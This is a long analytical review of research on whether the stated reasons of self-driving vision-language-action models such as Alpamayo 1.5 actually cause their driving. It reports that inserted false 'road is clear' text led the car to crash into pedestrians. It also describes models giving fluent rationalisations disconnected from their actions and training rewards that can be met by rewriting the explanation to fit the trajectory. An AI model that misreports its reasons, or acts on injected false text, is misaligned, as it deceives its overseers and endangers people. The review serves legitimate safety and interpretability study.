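Alpamayo 1.5's actions matched its own text less often. As it approached a stopped car blocking its lane, agreement fell to 13% at 10 to 20 metres. Nguyen and colleagues explain that Alpamayo brakes early and is soon crawling, but keeps generating instructions to slow down. This kind of mismatch is weak evidence about whether the text helped to start the braking.

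Inserting "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" on the empty city street shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres. The same sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A text that called for acceleration on a clear road increased it by 0.08 metres. All three changes were in the direction the text implied, and the pattern was the same on a suburban street.

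The effect grew when the text stayed in place while the car drove. After 5.9 seconds, the text about an invented obstacle had left the car 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On the suburban street, Alpamayo usually wrote about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and it got stuck and failed to finish the route in all four attempts. With the acceleration text inserted, it finished every time. This is good evidence that its own mistaken text had kept it from finishing.

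Nguyen and colleagues report a test with shuffled text for ORION, but no test with shuffled or paraphrased text for Alpamayo. "Stop" and "accelerate" had opposite effects, which makes an arbitrary reaction unlikely but doesn't show that the part after "because" matters. Each inserted sentence changed both the decision and the reason, and the decision alone could explain the effect. Citing a pedestrian or a car had similar effects, which is consistent with the model using only the decision, but a model that used the reason should also stop for either.

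### Changed meaning measured against blank cameras

Manalu and colleagues used recorded real drives instead of a simulator: 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV collection. They made five kinds of edit to each model's text:

- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They swapped in a decision from another scene.
- They had a language model rewrite it with a different decision.
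- They negated the decision using a fixed template.

The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
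| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

ORION and AutoVLA reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. For ORION, this fits the simulator results. AutoVLA's response to meaning was inconsistent, since its plans changed somewhat when its decision was rewritten but hardly at all when the decision was negated.

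All three changes of meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's plan, by 14 to 19% of the camera effect. Deleting the text moved the plan only about as much as paraphrasing it did. Alpamayo 1.5 can apparently reach much the same plan from the images and motion alone, but a wrong text still changes the plan. The text can therefore influence the action without being necessary for it.

ADE measures how far the plans moved but not in which direction, so these figures can't show whether they moved as the new words implied. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's plans did so for braking. Neither study measured whether steering shifted left or right after an edit.

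Manalu and colleagues did check whether the unedited plans ended on the stated side in scenes where the text described a move left or right. AutoVLA's plans did so in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the half expected by chance.

Agreement and dependence therefore come apart in both directions:

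| Model | Does the text match the action? | Does changing the meaning change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Usually, for speed | Not in the way the words imply |
| AutoVLA | Usually, for direction | A little, and inconsistently |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Often not, for speed or direction | Yes, moderately, and as implied for speed |

AutoVLA's text and actions may agree well because both depend on the driving instruction it receives as input. For example, an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn.

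Text can also influence an action that contradicts it, because an action can have several causes. Suppose the images and motion record alone would make the car brake at 2 m/s², and adding the text "continue" reduces this to 1.8 m/s². The text has influenced the plan, but the car still brakes. Detecting both the influence and the contradiction requires checking for each.

### Do the studies disagree about Alpamayo?

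Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text strong, while Manalu and colleagues call it weak. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave the model texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres in a single scene, and its trajectory stayed the same. This shows only that the text sometimes has no effect, which could be true of many scenes even if the average effect is a few tenths of a metre.

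The other two studies differ in setting. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real driving, so CARLA's artificial streets are unfamiliar to it. Nguyen and colleagues think this weakens its vision and gives the text more influence, so they treat their effect sizes as upper limits. The PhysicalAI-AV scenes are in Alpamayo's native format and should give a more realistic figure.

Much of the disagreement, however, comes from the yardsticks. Nguyen and colleagues rely partly on Cohen's $d$, which divides the average effect by its typical variation. For the invented car, $d$ was −1.04, a large value by the usual conventions. That means the effect was consistent, not that it was large in metres. A car that falls 0.39 metres behind in two seconds has an extra deceleration $b$ given by

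$$\tfrac12\,b\,(2)^2=0.39,\qquad b\approx 0.2\ \text{m/s}^2$$

which is roughly a tenth of the braking in an ordinary stop. By that standard, Alpamayo barely obeyed the order to stop.

This also allows a rough comparison with the real scenes. If the extra deceleration stayed constant over Alpamayo's full plan of $T=6.4$ seconds, the average displacement would be

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \tfrac12\,b\,t^2\,dt=\frac{bT^2}{6}\approx 1.3\ \text{m}$$

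Manalu and colleagues measured 0.64 metres for rewritten decisions. One might expect a difference of about a factor of two from a simulator that weakens the model's vision, especially since some of their edits changed only the steering. The two studies therefore found effects of similar size but described them differently.

The 20-metre gap after 5.9 seconds is much larger because the wrong text remained in place for every new plan. Each plan starts from the lower speed left by earlier plans, and the motion record shows the car already slowing, which may lead the model to slow further. A false sentence would probably have little effect if it appeared once, but could stop the car if the model kept repeating it.

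### Left, right and the curve of the road

The direction test may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose stated direction matched its planned path only about as often as chance would predict. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), which describes Alpamayo-R1 under its later name, the model plans 6.4 seconds ahead in coordinates fixed to the car, so "left" means left of where the car was pointing at the start, not left of its lane. Manalu and colleagues don't mention any correction for curves in the road.

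A car that follows a bend of radius $R$ for a distance $d$ ends up about $d^2/2R$ to one side of its original heading. At 10 m/s, it covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 1 kilometre, which most drivers would hardly notice, the sideways shift is

$$\frac{64^2}{2\times 1000}\approx 2\ \text{m}$$

Alpamayo's texts often describe small movements, such as a nudge to the right to clear construction barricades. If the nudge were half a metre, a left-hand bend with a radius below about 4 kilometres would still put the end of the path on the left, and the test would count a correct sentence as a contradiction. A car that starts pointing one degree away from its lane would produce a similar error. AutoVLA's scenes are less prone to these errors, because the paths it described as left and right ended 7 metres apart at the median, which suggests that many were full turns.

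Curvature is probably not the whole explanation. If it scattered the endpoints to either side with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and every nudge moved the car half a metre in the stated direction, agreement should be about 54%, or 84 of Alpamayo 1.5's 155 scenes. The actual number was 71, about two standard errors lower. The remaining difference could be chance, but the test also uses only the endpoint, so it misses a nudge around a parked lorry if the car returns to its lane within six seconds.

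A fairer test would have Alpamayo plan the same scene twice, once with "nudge left" and once with "nudge right", and measure the sideways distance between the two paths. The road's curvature would be the same in both, so it would cancel out. Until someone reports such a test, the safest reading is that Alpamayo's stated direction doesn't predict which side its path ends on, and that the reason is unclear.

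### Which training made the difference?

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1 in both studies. In CARLA, the invented pedestrian shortened R1's plans by only 0.04 metres, and the invented car by only 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA used in 1.5 partly to make the text and the action agree more closely. Both studies used the public R1 weights, which had only supervised training, although the *Alpamayo-R1* paper also describes reinforcement learning.

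Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the stronger response, but the comparison can't separate it from other changes between the two public models. Although Manalu and colleagues say the models differ only in this last stage of training, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) lists a newer underlying language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and Nguyen and colleagues say 1.5 also learned from more data. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would take two copies of the same model, only one of them trained with it. None of these studies tested NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super.

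### Removing the object that the reason names

Editing the text tests whether the action depends on the reason, but not whether the reason depends on the scene. To test that, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in each model's reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view and frame. They then ran the model again without editing its text.

A removed truck's shadow or the red glow of its tail lights could still reveal that it had been there. They therefore chose an image-editing tool that also removes such traces. Five people had rated it 4.61 out of 5 on average, well above two alternatives. They also discarded scenes where traces were still visible, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

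The new texts no longer described the missing object as present or relevant in any of these scenes. A generator that relied only on learned phrasing or the car's motion would sometimes still have mentioned the truck, so the models' references to objects seem to come from what the cameras show.

The trajectories didn't always follow the new texts. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

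Such a result could mean that the truck never affected the path, in which case the first text was wrong about the cause, or that the truck was one of several sufficient causes. In either case, the second text doesn't describe what the car planned to do. Manalu and colleagues give examples of these mismatches but no count, so it isn't clear how common they are.

If the text and the trajectory both change after an object disappears, that doesn't prove the trajectory depends on the text either, because the model may have updated each separately from the new images, as ORION seems to do with its text and speed. It would help to combine the two interventions by removing the truck from the images but inserting the original sentence about it. If the car still nudged right, the sentence would be influencing the path, and if it drove straight on, the truck's image would have been the cause.

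In a related test, Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have moved off if the light had been red. Across models, the share of correct answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths (a correlation of −0.1), so a model can drive accurately and still be poor at explaining causes in words, or the reverse. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason2, although answers in the wrong format also counted as errors.

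### When a wrong reason steers the car

If a stated reason influences the action, mistakes in the reason also influence the action. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 the false statement that the road was clear, with an instruction to accelerate. Without the inserted text, the car stopped every time.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
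|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The results suggest that the text can override vision when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it dominates the image. Four runs per obstacle are too few to interpret the difference between the two pedestrian positions, but the contrast with the stopped car is large. The unfamiliar simulator may have made the pedestrians harder for Alpamayo to recognise, so the crash rate on real roads could be lower.

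Text that the model writes itself can be dangerous too, not just text that a tester inserts. In the scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, 17 to 19% of Alpamayo 1.5's own texts mentioned something that wasn't there. Leaving out a real pedestrian is more dangerous than inventing an obstacle, which mostly causes needless braking, as on the suburban street where the car got stuck.

Nguyen and colleagues think that connecting the text tightly to the action makes the text a better explanation but also lets errors in the text affect the driving. They use ORION as an example of a loose connection, which in their view protects the driving from those errors but makes the text unreliable as an explanation. ORION isn't a good example of robustness, though, because its plans changed by several metres when the text was nonsense, even though they didn't depend on the text's meaning. A better example would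 be a model whose plan stayed the same whatever text it received.

The trade-off is also less strict than it sounds, because the text doesn't need equal influence in every direction. A planner could let the text make the car more cautious but never less so. Let $b_v$ be the braking that the images and motion call for, and $b_z$ the braking that the text calls for. The car would then apply

$$b=\max(b_v,\,b_z)$$

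If a pedestrian in the images required braking at 3 m/s² and the text described the road as clear, the car would still brake at 3 m/s². If the text correctly described a hazard that the rest of the system had missed, the car would brake because of the text.

This wouldn't prevent needless stops, and braking hard for an animal that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. It also requires a planner that can compute $b_v$ without the text, whereas Alpamayo's action expert processes images and text together. Whenever $b_v$ is the larger of the two, the text isn't the reason for the braking. The car would have to record that the planner had overridden the text, or a passenger would read "the road is clear" during an emergency stop.

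## Agreement between scene, reason and motion, as a test and as a training goal

A tester can take a model's outputs from an ordinary drive and check whether the text matches the scene and whether the planned motion matches the text. This is easier than editing the model's text or erasing an object from its camera images, which requires access to the model and time to run every scene again. A computer in the car could do these checks during the drive.

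Such checks can't show that the text caused the motion. ORION's text usually matched its change of speed, but when the text was edited, the speed didn't follow the new meaning. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models that reason in text, calls reasoning faithful only if it is consistent and influences the answer. Foutter and colleagues use "behavioural" faithfulness for checks on observed outputs, but Manalu and colleagues use it for tests that intervene.

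### Keywords, object labels and speed limits

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded scenes, with a different random seed each time. Software searched the 300 resulting texts for words for ten kinds of object and ten kinds of action, then compared the objects with machine-made labels of the scene and the actions with the planned trajectory. The overall "fidelity" was 42.5%, the average of 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for actions.

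The object score divides the objects that the text and the scene share by all the objects in either:

$$F_{\text{entity}}=\frac{|E_{\text{text}}\cap E_{\text{scene}}|}{|E_{\text{text}}\cup E_{\text{relevant}}|}$$

where $E_{\text{relevant}}$ contains the objects near enough to the car to count. Suppose there is a car ahead, another car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement. The text "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" names one of the three and scores 33%, close to the reported average. But NVIDIA trained Alpamayo to write texts like this, since its labelling rules keep only the causes that directly influenced the decision. A low score can therefore mean only that the text was short.

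The rules for what counts as relevant are also a problem. A pedestrian counts if they are within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, so the text is penalised for omitting someone on the pavement behind the car. Mayumu and colleagues report 94 missed pedestrians in a third of the "pedestrian-relevant" scenes, but 94 is a third of all 282 outputs they scored. They ran each scene three times, so one pedestrian can be counted three times.

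The rule is too lenient for vehicles. It defines a "lead vehicle" as any vehicle ahead, at any distance, that is less than 4 metres to the left or right. Lanes are often about 3.5 metres wide, so a car in the next lane can count as one, which may help explain why 98.1% of the lead vehicles mentioned in the texts passed the check. The labels cover only cars, people, trailers and trams, so they can't be used to confirm a red light.

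A text that announces a stop passes only if the car's speed at the end of the plan is below 0.5 m/s. A car doing 15 m/s that brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² for a red light 56 metres ahead needs 7.5 seconds to stop. Alpamayo's plan covers only 6.4 seconds, when the car would still be doing 2.2 m/s, so the rule counts this as a failure to stop. Of the texts that announced a stop, 37.9% failed, but some of those cars may have been braking correctly.

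The consistency figures are also hard to reconcile. Mayumu and colleagues report a mean consistency between text and motion of 48.3%, but the rates they give for individual actions are all higher: 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for decelerating and 100% for both lane keeping and nudges. They count 78 mismatches (26% of the outputs) but put 53.3% of the outputs in the low-consistency group. Perhaps texts scored zero when the software found no recognisable action in them.

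They attribute the difference between steering and speed to the design of Alpamayo's trajectory decoder, which they think handles sideways movement more naturally than a commitment to slow down. But the perfect score for nudges conflicts with the result from Manalu and colleagues, who found that the same model's path ended on the stated side only about half the time. The gap is wide enough that each study's matching rules probably account for much of what it found.

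### A criterion that favours disconnected text

Mayumu and colleagues also propose a mathematical criterion. For a perfectly faithful model, they write,

$$I(R;T\mid X)\approx 0$$

where $R$ is the text, $T$ the trajectory and $X$ the scene. The quantity $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the text tells you about the trajectory once you know the scene. They reason that a faithful text is grounded in the scene and so adds nothing to it.

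This criterion gets the result backwards when either of two actions would be reasonable, as when a traffic light turns amber as the car approaches. One model writes "stop" half the time and "continue" the other half, and always does what it wrote. Its text gives one full bit of information about the trajectory, so it fails the criterion. A second model picks its text and its trajectory by separate coin tosses. It passes because its text gives no information about the trajectory, although the two contradict each other half the time.

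Their evidence instead concerns how fidelity relates to error. Outputs with low fidelity had an average error of 2.28 metres, against 1.69 metres for those with high fidelity. That is useful for monitoring, but difficult scenes could easily make both the text and the trajectory worse.

### Blur, fog and shuffled answers

In another test, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front-camera images and covered a tenth of each. Both the text and the trajectory changed in 83.4% of 265 outputs, which they call the faithful response. In 14.3%, only the trajectory changed, which they call a silent failure because anyone watching the text would not notice the change.

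If the text and the trajectory both change, that doesn't prove the explanation is faithful, because each may have followed the images separately, as with erased objects. Text that stays the same when the trajectory changes isn't necessarily a rationalisation either, since "stop for the red light" can remain the right explanation when the car plans to stop a metre later.

The test also needs a measure of how much the text varies when only the random seed changes. In 88 of the 100 scenes, the three texts generated with different seeds weren't all the same. Between 59% and 88% of all pairs of texts therefore differed, depending on how often two of the three matched. Blurring changed the text in 85% of cases, so it may have had anything from no effect on the text to a considerable one.

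Priyadershi and Frtunikj, at NVIDIA, have studied degraded input on a larger scale. In *When and How Severely* (2026), they evaluated Alpamayo-R1 on 15,968 combinations of a clip and an "attack" to find out when the planner starts to fail and how badly. In related work on 1,996 scenes, they added noise at four strengths, two extremes of lighting and two levels of fog. When the model's text changed, the trajectory moved 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same. They argue that a change in the text could warn of an unreliable plan.

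Changes in the text and changes in the trajectory are strongly associated, but thick fog would produce this association even if the text had no influence on the driving. The correlation between them was 0.99 across the eight kinds of damage and 0.53 across individual samples. The first figure is what one would expect if the severity of the damage caused both changes. A car in fog also has no clear version of the same view, so there is no baseline text to compare with its current text. Each text could be compared with the previous one, but ordinary variation between texts would then trigger false alarms.

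Changes unrelated to the scene can also affect the text. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models multiple-choice questions about driving scenes and shuffled the order of the options over several rounds. GPT-4o answered 76.2% of questions correctly in a single round and 66.1% correctly in every round, so most of its correct answers were stable. LLaVA-Next-13B fell from 41.8% to 18.7%, losing more than half of its correct answers.

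These models answer questions and don't drive, so the results don't show whether an action matches its reason. The results do matter for the studies below, which use models of this general kind to judge the agreement between scene, text and motion. A model whose judgement depends on the layout of the question would add errors of its own.

### A monitor that knows where the lane goes

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people label 150 pairs of text and trajectory, which they collected from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Annotators first judged the text without using the trajectory. They counted a text as reliable if its claims about the scene were accurate, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and those claims justified the manoeuvre.

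A third of the texts failed, and 43 of those 50 included a false or unsupported claim about the scene. In one, Alpamayo's text described keeping a distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but the vehicle was in the next lane. That text could well have passed Mayumu and colleagues' 4-metre rule. Of the 52 texts about following another vehicle, 40 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. Yu and colleagues chose scenes to cover many kinds of decision, so these rates don't describe typical driving.

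For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues built three automatic monitors to detect such inconsistencies. The simplest converts the text and the trajectory into labels from a fixed vocabulary and checks that they match. The second gives a judge, usually a language model, the text and the planned positions and speeds. The third adds a map, so that the judge also has the car's distance from the centre of its lane. In the table, the judge for the second and third monitors is Claude Opus 5.5. The $F_1$ score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of inconsistencies that the monitor finds, and its maximum is 1.

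| Monitor | Inconsistencies found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Judge with positions and speeds | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Judge with lane position as well | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |

The map mostly prevented false alarms on bends. In one scene, Alpamayo's stated plan was to nudge left because a rubbish bin was encroaching on its lane. The planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the car moved left as described, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Manalu and colleagues' direction test would have counted this scene as a mismatch, so curved roads probably explain at least part of Alpamayo 1.5's poor result on it.

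Annotators also judged a larger share of the inconsistent plans unsafe (7 of 26, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent plans). If safety and consistency were unrelated, at least 7 of the 9 unsafe plans would be inconsistent only about one time in a thousand. Even if Alpamayo's text were pure rationalisation, inconsistency would still be a useful warning sign as long as inconsistent plans were more likely to be unsafe.

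The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, while conventional safety monitors, which don't read the text, flagged 0 to 4. It also flagged 18 of the 91 safe plans. Alpamayo makes ten plans a second, so the monitor would raise about two false alarms every second, and the system would have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. Checking whether a plan matches its text also can't catch an unsafe plan that does what the text describes, as 5 of 15 did in a separate set of unsafe plans from hazardous scenes.

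Yu and colleagues tested the monitors only after people had removed the unreliable texts, which nobody would be there to do in a car on the road. In one unreliable text, Alpamayo proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was coming the other way. Given that text, a monitor would flag a trajectory that stayed in its lane and accept one that steered towards the oncoming car. The labels also come largely from one person. Two annotators used an initial set of 20 pairs to agree on the criteria, but the second labelled only ten of the remaining pairs.

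### Rewarding Alpamayo for doing what it wrote

If software can score agreement, developers can also train a model to score well. *Alpamayo-R1* gives the details of how NVIDIA did this. After supervised training, NVIDIA used GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at one scene. Each attempt consists of a text and a trajectory, and three rewards determine which attempts are better:

- A large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference text for the scene. It considers whether the decision is the same and whether the causes are right.
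- Rules translate the text and the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". The attempt earns 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the rules can't interpret the text.
- A trajectory reward favours plans that stay close to the human driver's path, avoid collisions and move smoothly.

NVIDIA's researchers tested combinations of these on a version with 0.5 billion parameters. In their table the last reward appears as "safety".

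| Training | ADE (m) | Text grade (of 5) | Text and action agree | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + text reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + text and agreement rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + all three | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, the model learned to write reasons that received much higher grades, but its driving became slightly less accurate and matched those reasons less often. NVIDIA's researchers describe its explanations as fluent but causally disconnected from the action.

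Adding the agreement reward reversed this and also made the trajectories more accurate, even though the table lists no reward for accurate trajectories in that row. The text reward brought the text closer to the driver's decision, and the agreement reward then brought the trajectory closer to the text. The text therefore seems to have provided useful information for the trajectory, at least during training.

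The text and agreement scores call for caution, because NVIDIA graded the finished model with the same critic that had supplied the text reward, and the agreement score measures what the rules had rewarded. Rules of this kind can also be unreliable. Yu and colleagues modelled their label-matching monitor on Alpamayo's vocabulary, and it found only 9 of the 26 inconsistencies that people saw. NVIDIA's own rules may work better. If Alpamayo 1.5 had already learned to satisfy similar rules, the monitor's task was also unusually hard, because the remaining inconsistencies would be the ones such rules miss.

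Neither text-related reward measures what the policy responded to. The agreement rules compare only the decision, so "stop for the van" and "stop for the light" earn the same reward if the car stops. The grader also checks the stated cause, but it treats as correct a reference text written by an annotator or a language model that watched a human drive. In the example of the red light and the braking car ahead, NVIDIA's labelling rules give the car as the cause. Policy A would therefore earn a higher reward for citing the car than for citing the light, which is what it actually responds to.

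### Five links and a critic called Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues think agreement between decision and motion is too weak a goal, because earlier reasoning steps can still be wrong or unconnected. Their critic, Pinocchio, therefore checks all five links in the trace, from the image to the trajectory.

The critic's training data consisted of 40,000 reasoning traces in four equal groups. One group contained annotations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another contained the planner's own outputs. The other two contained deliberate faults, made by swapping parts between traces or by having a language model insert contradictions. Gemini then labelled every link as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 of the traces, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The critic, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, learned to predict these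 labels and reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on 250 new examples.

The planner's reward combines accurate driving with the critic's estimates:

$$r=-\text{ADE}+\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}}\log c(u,v)+r_{\text{format}}$$

Here $c(u,v)$ is the critic's probability that a link is consistent, and the last term rewards the correct layout. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.1, the sum is −2.72. In this formula, that drop equals the penalty for 2.2 metres of extra trajectory error, so training strongly discourages contradictions.

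Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 American scenes and tested it on about 20,000 German ones. They compared Pinocchio with other rewards, including a judge that compares the text with the reference text, much as NVIDIA's grader does. They used Gemini to determine which links were consistent.

| Reward | ADE (m) | All five links | Description fits image | Trajectory fits justification |
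|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory error | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Judge of the text | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent traces, and its trajectories were only 3.7% less accurate than those of the planner trained on trajectory error alone. The judge of the text accounts for 14.1 of the 18 points gained in consistency between the second row and the last, so most of the gain doesn't require a critic that checks every link. On American scenes, Pinocchio's lead over the judge was smaller still, at 64.8% against 62.4%.

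The planner trained with Pinocchio's reward matched its motion to its text more often than the judge-trained planner did, but its descriptions fitted the image less often. Foutter and colleagues attribute the poorer descriptions to the critic, which was least accurate on the links that depend on the scene.

Over 20,000 scenes, a lead of 3.9 points is too large to be chance, but it could come from bias in the scoring. Gemini wrote the reasons that the planner first learned from, supplied the labels that trained the critic, and then scored the results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain vague phrase as consistent, the critic will learn to accept it, the planner will learn to write it, and Gemini will score it as consistent. The comparison with human annotators doesn't rule this out, because it used traces from before the planner had trained against the critic. It would be much better evidence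 if people rated a few hundred outputs from each finished planner without knowing which planner had produced them.

### Sixty-six scenes with added hazards

Foutter and colleagues expect faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. To test this, they used Gemini to add a hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle on the wrong side or a falling cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text responded to the hazard, whether the trajectory did, and whether the two matched. The table converts their percentages into numbers of scenes. Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes.

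| Model | Text responded | Trajectory responded | Both, and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Judge of the text | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Trajectory error | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The paper's abstract describes the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, which amounts to five successful scenes against three. If the two models were equally good, Pinocchio would get at least five of the eight successes more than a third of the time. Foutter and colleagues say that the results indicate a direction and don't measure driving competence, since none of the models had trained on generated images. They also acknowledge that all the scores are low.

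The other columns are more informative. The Pinocchio planner's trajectory responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but in 16 of them the text didn't give a matching account of why. If the text and the trajectory had responded independently of each other, both would have done so in about

$$66\times\frac{12}{66}\times\frac{21}{66}\approx 3.8$$

scenes, and the actual number was 5. Some overlap beyond chance would be likely even for unconnected outputs, because an obvious hazard is easier for both to pick up. So on these unfamiliar images, there is little sign that the planner trained for faithfulness chose its motion by way of its reasons. The numbers are too small to exclude a modest connection.

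### Faithful reasons or better rationalisations?

There is a good argument that rewarding agreement makes the text matter. Go back to the amber light, where the model could either stop or continue. If it chooses "stop" with probability $p$ and computes its trajectory without using the text, the two agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

With $p=0.5$, the text and motion of a model that plans without reading its own text agree only half the time. A model that reads its text before planning can agree every time, so the reward favours models that do this. Alpamayo's text varies a lot between random seeds, so some of its decisions may also be ones that could go either way. The improved trajectories in NVIDIA's table also suggest this.

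The best evidence is that Alpamayo 1.5, which had this kind of training, depends more on its text than the public Alpamayo-R1 does, although the reward may not be the cause. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to false text, which a model that had only learned to describe its plans more accurately would not have done.

Rewarding agreement can also produce rationalisation, because a model can earn the reward by changing the text to suit the trajectory as well as by changing the trajectory to suit the text. The same network processes the images for both, so it can already contain a good estimate of the coming action when it starts to write. Most driving scenes also leave little choice. If the text and the trajectory each choose to stop at a red light 99% of the time, they agree about 98% of the time even when neither influences the other, which leaves the reward little to improve. The model could even raise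 its score at an amber light by always stopping, without using its text to choose the trajectory.

Foutter and colleagues also compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The trajectories often improved in scenes where an annotator judged the text to be no better, or even worse. One of their own planners received a reward based on swapping other text into its reasoning, which comes closer to rewarding influence itself. All five of its links were consistent in 43.9% of German scenes, almost the same as when the reward was based on trajectory error alone. Agreement and influence therefore seem to be separate training goals, as well as separate properties to test.

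Both arguments can be right about different parts of the sentence. Rewarding agreement probably makes the trajectory depend more on the stated decision, at least where the scene leaves the decision open. NVIDIA's rewards don't make the trajectory depend on the words after "because", which only have to resemble the reference text. Pinocchio compares the trajectory with the whole justification, but a braking trajectory fits "slow down for the light" and "slow down for the car ahead" equally well. The trained model will probably carry out the decision it states, but give the reason an observer would give for it.

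Agreement also loses its value as a test once a model is trained on it. A mismatch is one of the few visible signs that a model's explanation is unconnected to its driving, and training the model to avoid mismatches will make them rarer whether or not the connection has improved. Developers who reward agreement therefore need a separate check that they never use in training.

Training could directly reward explanations that name the cause of the motion. When the model writes that it is stopping for the car ahead, the training software could erase that car from the images, run the model again, and reward the original sentence only if the new plan no longer stops. For policy B, this would favour "because the car in front is braking" over "because the light is red", regardless of what the annotator had written. Each test would need at least one more run of the model and a convincing edit of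 every camera image. If two reasons were each sufficient for stopping, an explanation that named either one would get no reward.

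## What stated reasons do for passengers, engineers and investigators

An unfaithful reason can still be useful, depending on what the listener wants to do with it. Kim and colleagues named three purposes for explanations in self-driving cars: winning people's acceptance, letting them anticipate what the car will do, and letting passenger and car communicate their preferences. They expected rationalisations to help mainly with the first. Rationalisations are even riskier for engineers looking for faults and investigators reconstructing accidents.

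### Acceptance

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 students drive a simulator that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Just before it braked, a voice told some drivers what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some why ("Obstacle ahead") and some both. The rest heard nothing. Drivers who heard the reason rated the car more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (24.3 against 21.4, apparently out of 40).

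Those who heard both messages strayed over the edge of the road least often, 1.1 times on average compared with 2.8 for those who heard only that the car was braking. This was the only one of six driving measures that differed significantly, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Those who heard both messages also felt the most anxious.

The stated reason, "Obstacle ahead", was the real cause of the braking, because the researchers had programmed the car to brake for obstacles. They didn't test a reason that was true of the road but wasn't the cause. Such a reason probably wouldn't have changed drivers' acceptance, since they couldn't see the program and the words would have sounded the same.

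People do react to a reason that is visibly wrong. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of simulated drives, each in three versions with identical, lawful driving but different explanations. For example, when a pedestrian crossed, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and a third also gave the wrong action, "Merging right".

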